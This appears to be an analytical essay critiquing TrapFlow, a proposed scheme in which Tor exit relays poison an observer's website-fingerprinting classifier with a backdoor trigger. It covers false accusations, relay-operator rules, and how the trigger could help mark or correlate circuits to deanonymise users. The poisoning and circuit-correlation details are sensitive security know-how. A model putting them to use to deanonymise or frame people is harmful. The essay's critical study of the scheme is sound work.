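|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,050 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 4,455 | 18 |
| 100 | 4,496 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 4,500 | 0.2 |

Perry warns that fingerprinting papers often underestimate how much unrelated activity an observer must sort through. A backdoor makes this sorting harder for rare pages, which are often the ones an authority most wants to watch. It also distorts traffic totals. In the original example, the target page appears to receive more than five times its real traffic, and an authority might respond by blocking the site or investigating the people who run it.

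Poisoning would do less damage to surveillance of a single suspect. If 40 of a suspect's 200 page loads are real visits to the target page and 5% of the remaining 160 carry the trigger, the observer can expect about seven false reports, so 85% of the reports are true. But if the suspect has never visited the page, the same rates produce nine reports, all false. An investigator who already believes the suspect is guilty could easily take them as confirmation.

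An observer who learns that the classifier has a backdoor needs to check every report, because they may not know which page is the target, how many page loads carry the trigger or whether there is a second backdoor. A careful police force might start using the reports only as leads, not as evidence. Another observer might switch to more intrusive methods, such as seizing devices or demanding records from websites. An observer who never discovers the backdoor will keep trusting the reports, which is the worst case for anyone the classifier wrongly links to the target page.

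### People wrongly linked to a page

Suppose someone opens a news site through Tor, and the exit relay adds the trigger. The page loads normally, but the observer's log records a visit to the target page, which might belong to an abortion clinic, a banned political party or an extremist forum. The user doesn't know about the trigger or the log, and would find it very hard to disprove the visit because Tor hides the destination from their internet provider and the target site's records contain only the addresses of exit relays.

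Police have misinterpreted Tor traffic before. The digital rights group EFF reports that police in the United States and elsewhere have wrongly suspected exit relay operators of crimes because illegal traffic seemed to come from their relays, though EFF knows of nobody who has been sued or prosecuted for running a relay. Officers have sometimes seized equipment, and in 2016 Seattle police mistakenly raided a privacy activist's home. These mistakes didn't involve fingerprinting. An investigator can avoid them by checking the IP address against the public list of Tor relays, but no such list exists for checking a fingerprinting report.

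An observer might try to reduce errors by waiting for several reports about the same person, which works when errors are independent. With the 0.5% false-alarm rate of k-fingerprinting, a person who loads an unmonitored page ten times would cause 0.05 false reports on average. But Liang and colleagues want the trigger in every load of a protected site, so that an observer can't avoid it by selecting unaltered loads. At the assumed 90% rate, ten loads would cause nine false reports, all for the same page, and the repetition would make the false evidence look stronger.

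Real visitors to the target page may benefit from the false reports. If a court knows that only 18% of reports are true, a report by itself proves very little, and anyone accused can point to the backdoor. This helps only where the accused can see and challenge the evidence. A security service that questions everyone reported will question about 4,500 extra people if each false report concerns a different person.

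### Choosing the target page

Liang and colleagues suggest using a frequently visited website, such as Google, as the target. This seems like the decent choice, because a false report that someone visited Google is unlikely to hurt them. A larger share of the reports are also true, as the table shows, but an observer gains little from learning who uses Google.

A classifier can output only the labels it was trained on. Cherubin and colleagues concluded that fingerprinting is probably infeasible in the real world for more than a small set of sites, and an observer who monitors only a few would probably leave Google out. The observer might still record Google as one of many examples of unmonitored traffic. A trigger in the Google traffic could then train the classifier to label triggered traffic as unmonitored, which would be the best result for users because no one would be falsely accused.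 But observers usually record each unmonitored site only once or a few times, so a poisoner who alters one site's traffic would contribute very little to that class.

By contrast, an observer may load each page on the monitored list hundreds of times. These pages offer the best opportunity to plant a backdoor, but if the observer watches dissidents or patients, falsely reporting a visit to one of them could also do the most harm. A poisoner who wants to protect people from such an observer may therefore have to cast suspicion on some of those same people. Liang and colleagues treat the choice of target mainly as a technical matter that changes accuracy by a few points.

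Consent is also a problem. A website's owner can volunteer the site as a target even though its visitors may not agree, and an exit relay's operator can choose someone else's site without asking.

### What relays would have to do

Liang and colleagues argue that TrapFlow raises no ethical concerns beyond those of other padding defences. They write that it doesn't alter or delay users' real packets or add identifiers or signatures tied to particular users. The dummy packets look like standard Tor padding, and the receiving end discards them at once. The researchers add that the system uses Tor's existing interface for pluggable transports and imposes little overhead.

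This is a reasonable defence of the prototype, because its traffic came from automated browsers and users choose whether to turn on a pluggable transport. At an exit relay, users wouldn't make that choice. The comparison with other padding also leaves out the main ethical difference, which is that a backdoor is meant to make the observer report one particular page. Ordinary padding is meant to make pages harder to tell apart, and any false reports are a side effect.

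In its *Expectations for Relay Operators*, updated in December 2025, the Tor Project tells operators, "Don't look at, or modify, network traffic." It also tells them not to modify the Tor software to examine its internal state, and to shut a relay down if they can't otherwise resist pressure to tap it or put a backdoor in it. That last rule concerns backdoors in relays, not in an observer's classifier, but an operator who ran TrapFlow privately would have to watch for visits to chosen destinations and change what those visitors receive, which seems to break the first rule whatever the motive.

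TrapFlow would also have exit relays treat some destinations differently, which the Tor Project is wary of. Its *How to configure outgoing filters on your Tor relay* tells operators that exit relays must not filter the traffic passing through them. In many countries, the rules that shield internet providers from liability for other people's content also protect relay operators, who would probably lose this protection if their exits filtered traffic. Adding dummy cells blocks nothing, so it isn't filtering in the usual sense, but it is uncertain whether a court would consider a relay that selects traffic by destination as neutral as one that doesn't.

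If the Tor Project officially adopted such a defence, operators would be running the standard software. Until then, anyone who wants to test it on real users should consult the Tor Research Safety Board, in line with the operator guidelines. Cherubin and colleagues did so for their exit-relay study.

The guidelines also limit what one operator could do, since nobody is supposed to run more than 20% of Tor's exit capacity. If an observer made 800 training visits to the target page, each on a new circuit, an operator at that limit would handle about 160 of them, far fewer than the 760 that TrapFlow's standard setting probably requires. To coordinate the trigger across several exits, volunteers who are supposed to be independent of each other would have to share a list of protected sites and a target.

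### A trigger can mark the traffic it protects

TrapFlow's trigger, a run of thousands of incoming cells, is easy to see. An observer who knows about TrapFlow can infer that the user is visiting a protected site, even without knowing which one. If only 100 sites are protected, the trigger narrows the possibilities from the whole web to those 100, and the observer can train a new classifier on just them.

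Tor Browser once had a similar problem with websites that also run an onion version. An optional setting made the browser load the ordinary site and then switch to the onion version automatically. Perry explains that an entry relay could recognize this sequence, which revealed a lot about the destination because few sites offered both versions. Tor Browser's developers removed the automatic option. TrapFlow could avoid the problem by protecting every site in the same way, but that would break the link between the trigger and the target page.

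The trigger could also help an observer sort true reports from false ones. If the poisoner alters 95% of all visits to the target page, the same share as 760 poisoned traces out of 800, then 950 of the 1,000 real visits in the example carry the trigger and 50 don't. The observer receives 5,405 reports with the trigger, about 18% of them true. The 50 reports without it are all true, so those visitors lose any deniability the false reports gave them.

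A more serious danger is that the trigger could help someone link the two ends of a connection. Perry discusses this danger with dropped cells, which a relay sends and the user's Tor client discards. A hostile exit relay can send these cells as a signal to a hostile entry relay, and together the two relays can identify who is visiting which site.

The signal works best before a page starts loading, when the connection should be silent. The entry relay can then close every circuit that lacks the signal, and the client keeps building new ones until it reaches a hostile exit. Suppose an adversary controls a tenth of Tor's entry capacity and a tenth of its exit capacity. Under Tor's original estimate, both ends of a circuit would be hostile in

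0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

of cases. By closing circuits without the signal, the adversary could raise this to about 10%.

The danger has a precedent. Perry writes that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University marked Tor circuits by changing cell headers and used the marks to help the FBI identify users. Tor clients now close a circuit when they receive that kind of mark.

TrapFlow sends its dummies during a page load, so an honest exit wouldn't create the silent-period signal. But Tor handles dropped cells by having clients close any circuit on which they receive invalid data. Arti, the newer Tor software, already checks for such cells, and an add-on does the same for the older software. TrapFlow's dummies may look like normal padding, but a client that hasn't asked for padding could reject them and cut off the page. Clients would need new rules to accept the dummies, and a hostile exit could try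 to exploit those rules. Allowing dummies only after page data starts to arrive would reduce that risk.

The pattern during the page load could still help an adversary. If someone at the entry side could distinguish only four lengths for each of TrapFlow's seven bursts, the bursts could form 4⁷, or 16,384, combinations. A distinctive pattern for each page load is enough to match a record kept at the exit with one kept at the entry, even though Liang and colleagues are right that the exit doesn't know the user and can't add a signature for a particular person. Ordinary packet timing often allows such a match anyway, but the trigger could make it faster and more reliable.

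An observer might be able to detect a large trigger without recording individual packets. Perry notes that a high-volume signal of dropped cells can be visible in netflow data, the connection summaries that many network operators collect. TrapFlow's heavy trigger adds about 10 megabytes to a page load, so it could make a visit noticeable in such data.

### Who pays for the extra traffic

In the example, 4,950 page loads of other sites carry the trigger. At 20,000 dummy cells each, they add about 51 gigabytes of traffic to Tor, whose bandwidth comes from volunteers. The light trigger would reduce this to about 10 gigabytes. For users with a mobile data limit, the dummy traffic also counts towards that limit, and they may not know why an ordinary page uses so much data. Cui and colleagues find that website fingerprinting defences often trade performance for privacy, but here some of the people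 affected, including the target page's visitors, get no protection in return.

Tor does use padding, but more narrowly. According to Perry, its fixed padding patterns for clients connecting to onion services disguise the connection set-up, not whole page loads. This padding still leaves patterns that an observer can recognize across several circuits.

Perry considers "ephemeral" padding a promising alternative. Each circuit gets a newly generated set of padding rules, and Tor could adjust the limits to balance protection against bandwidth and delay. Like TrapFlow, ephemeral padding is meant to counter observers who retrain on protected traffic, but it is designed to deny them a stable pattern to learn rather than teach them a false association. It doesn't need a target page, so it doesn't direct suspicion at anyone in particular. In simulations of Tor, it made circuits substantially harder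 to identify, but Tor hasn't deployed it.
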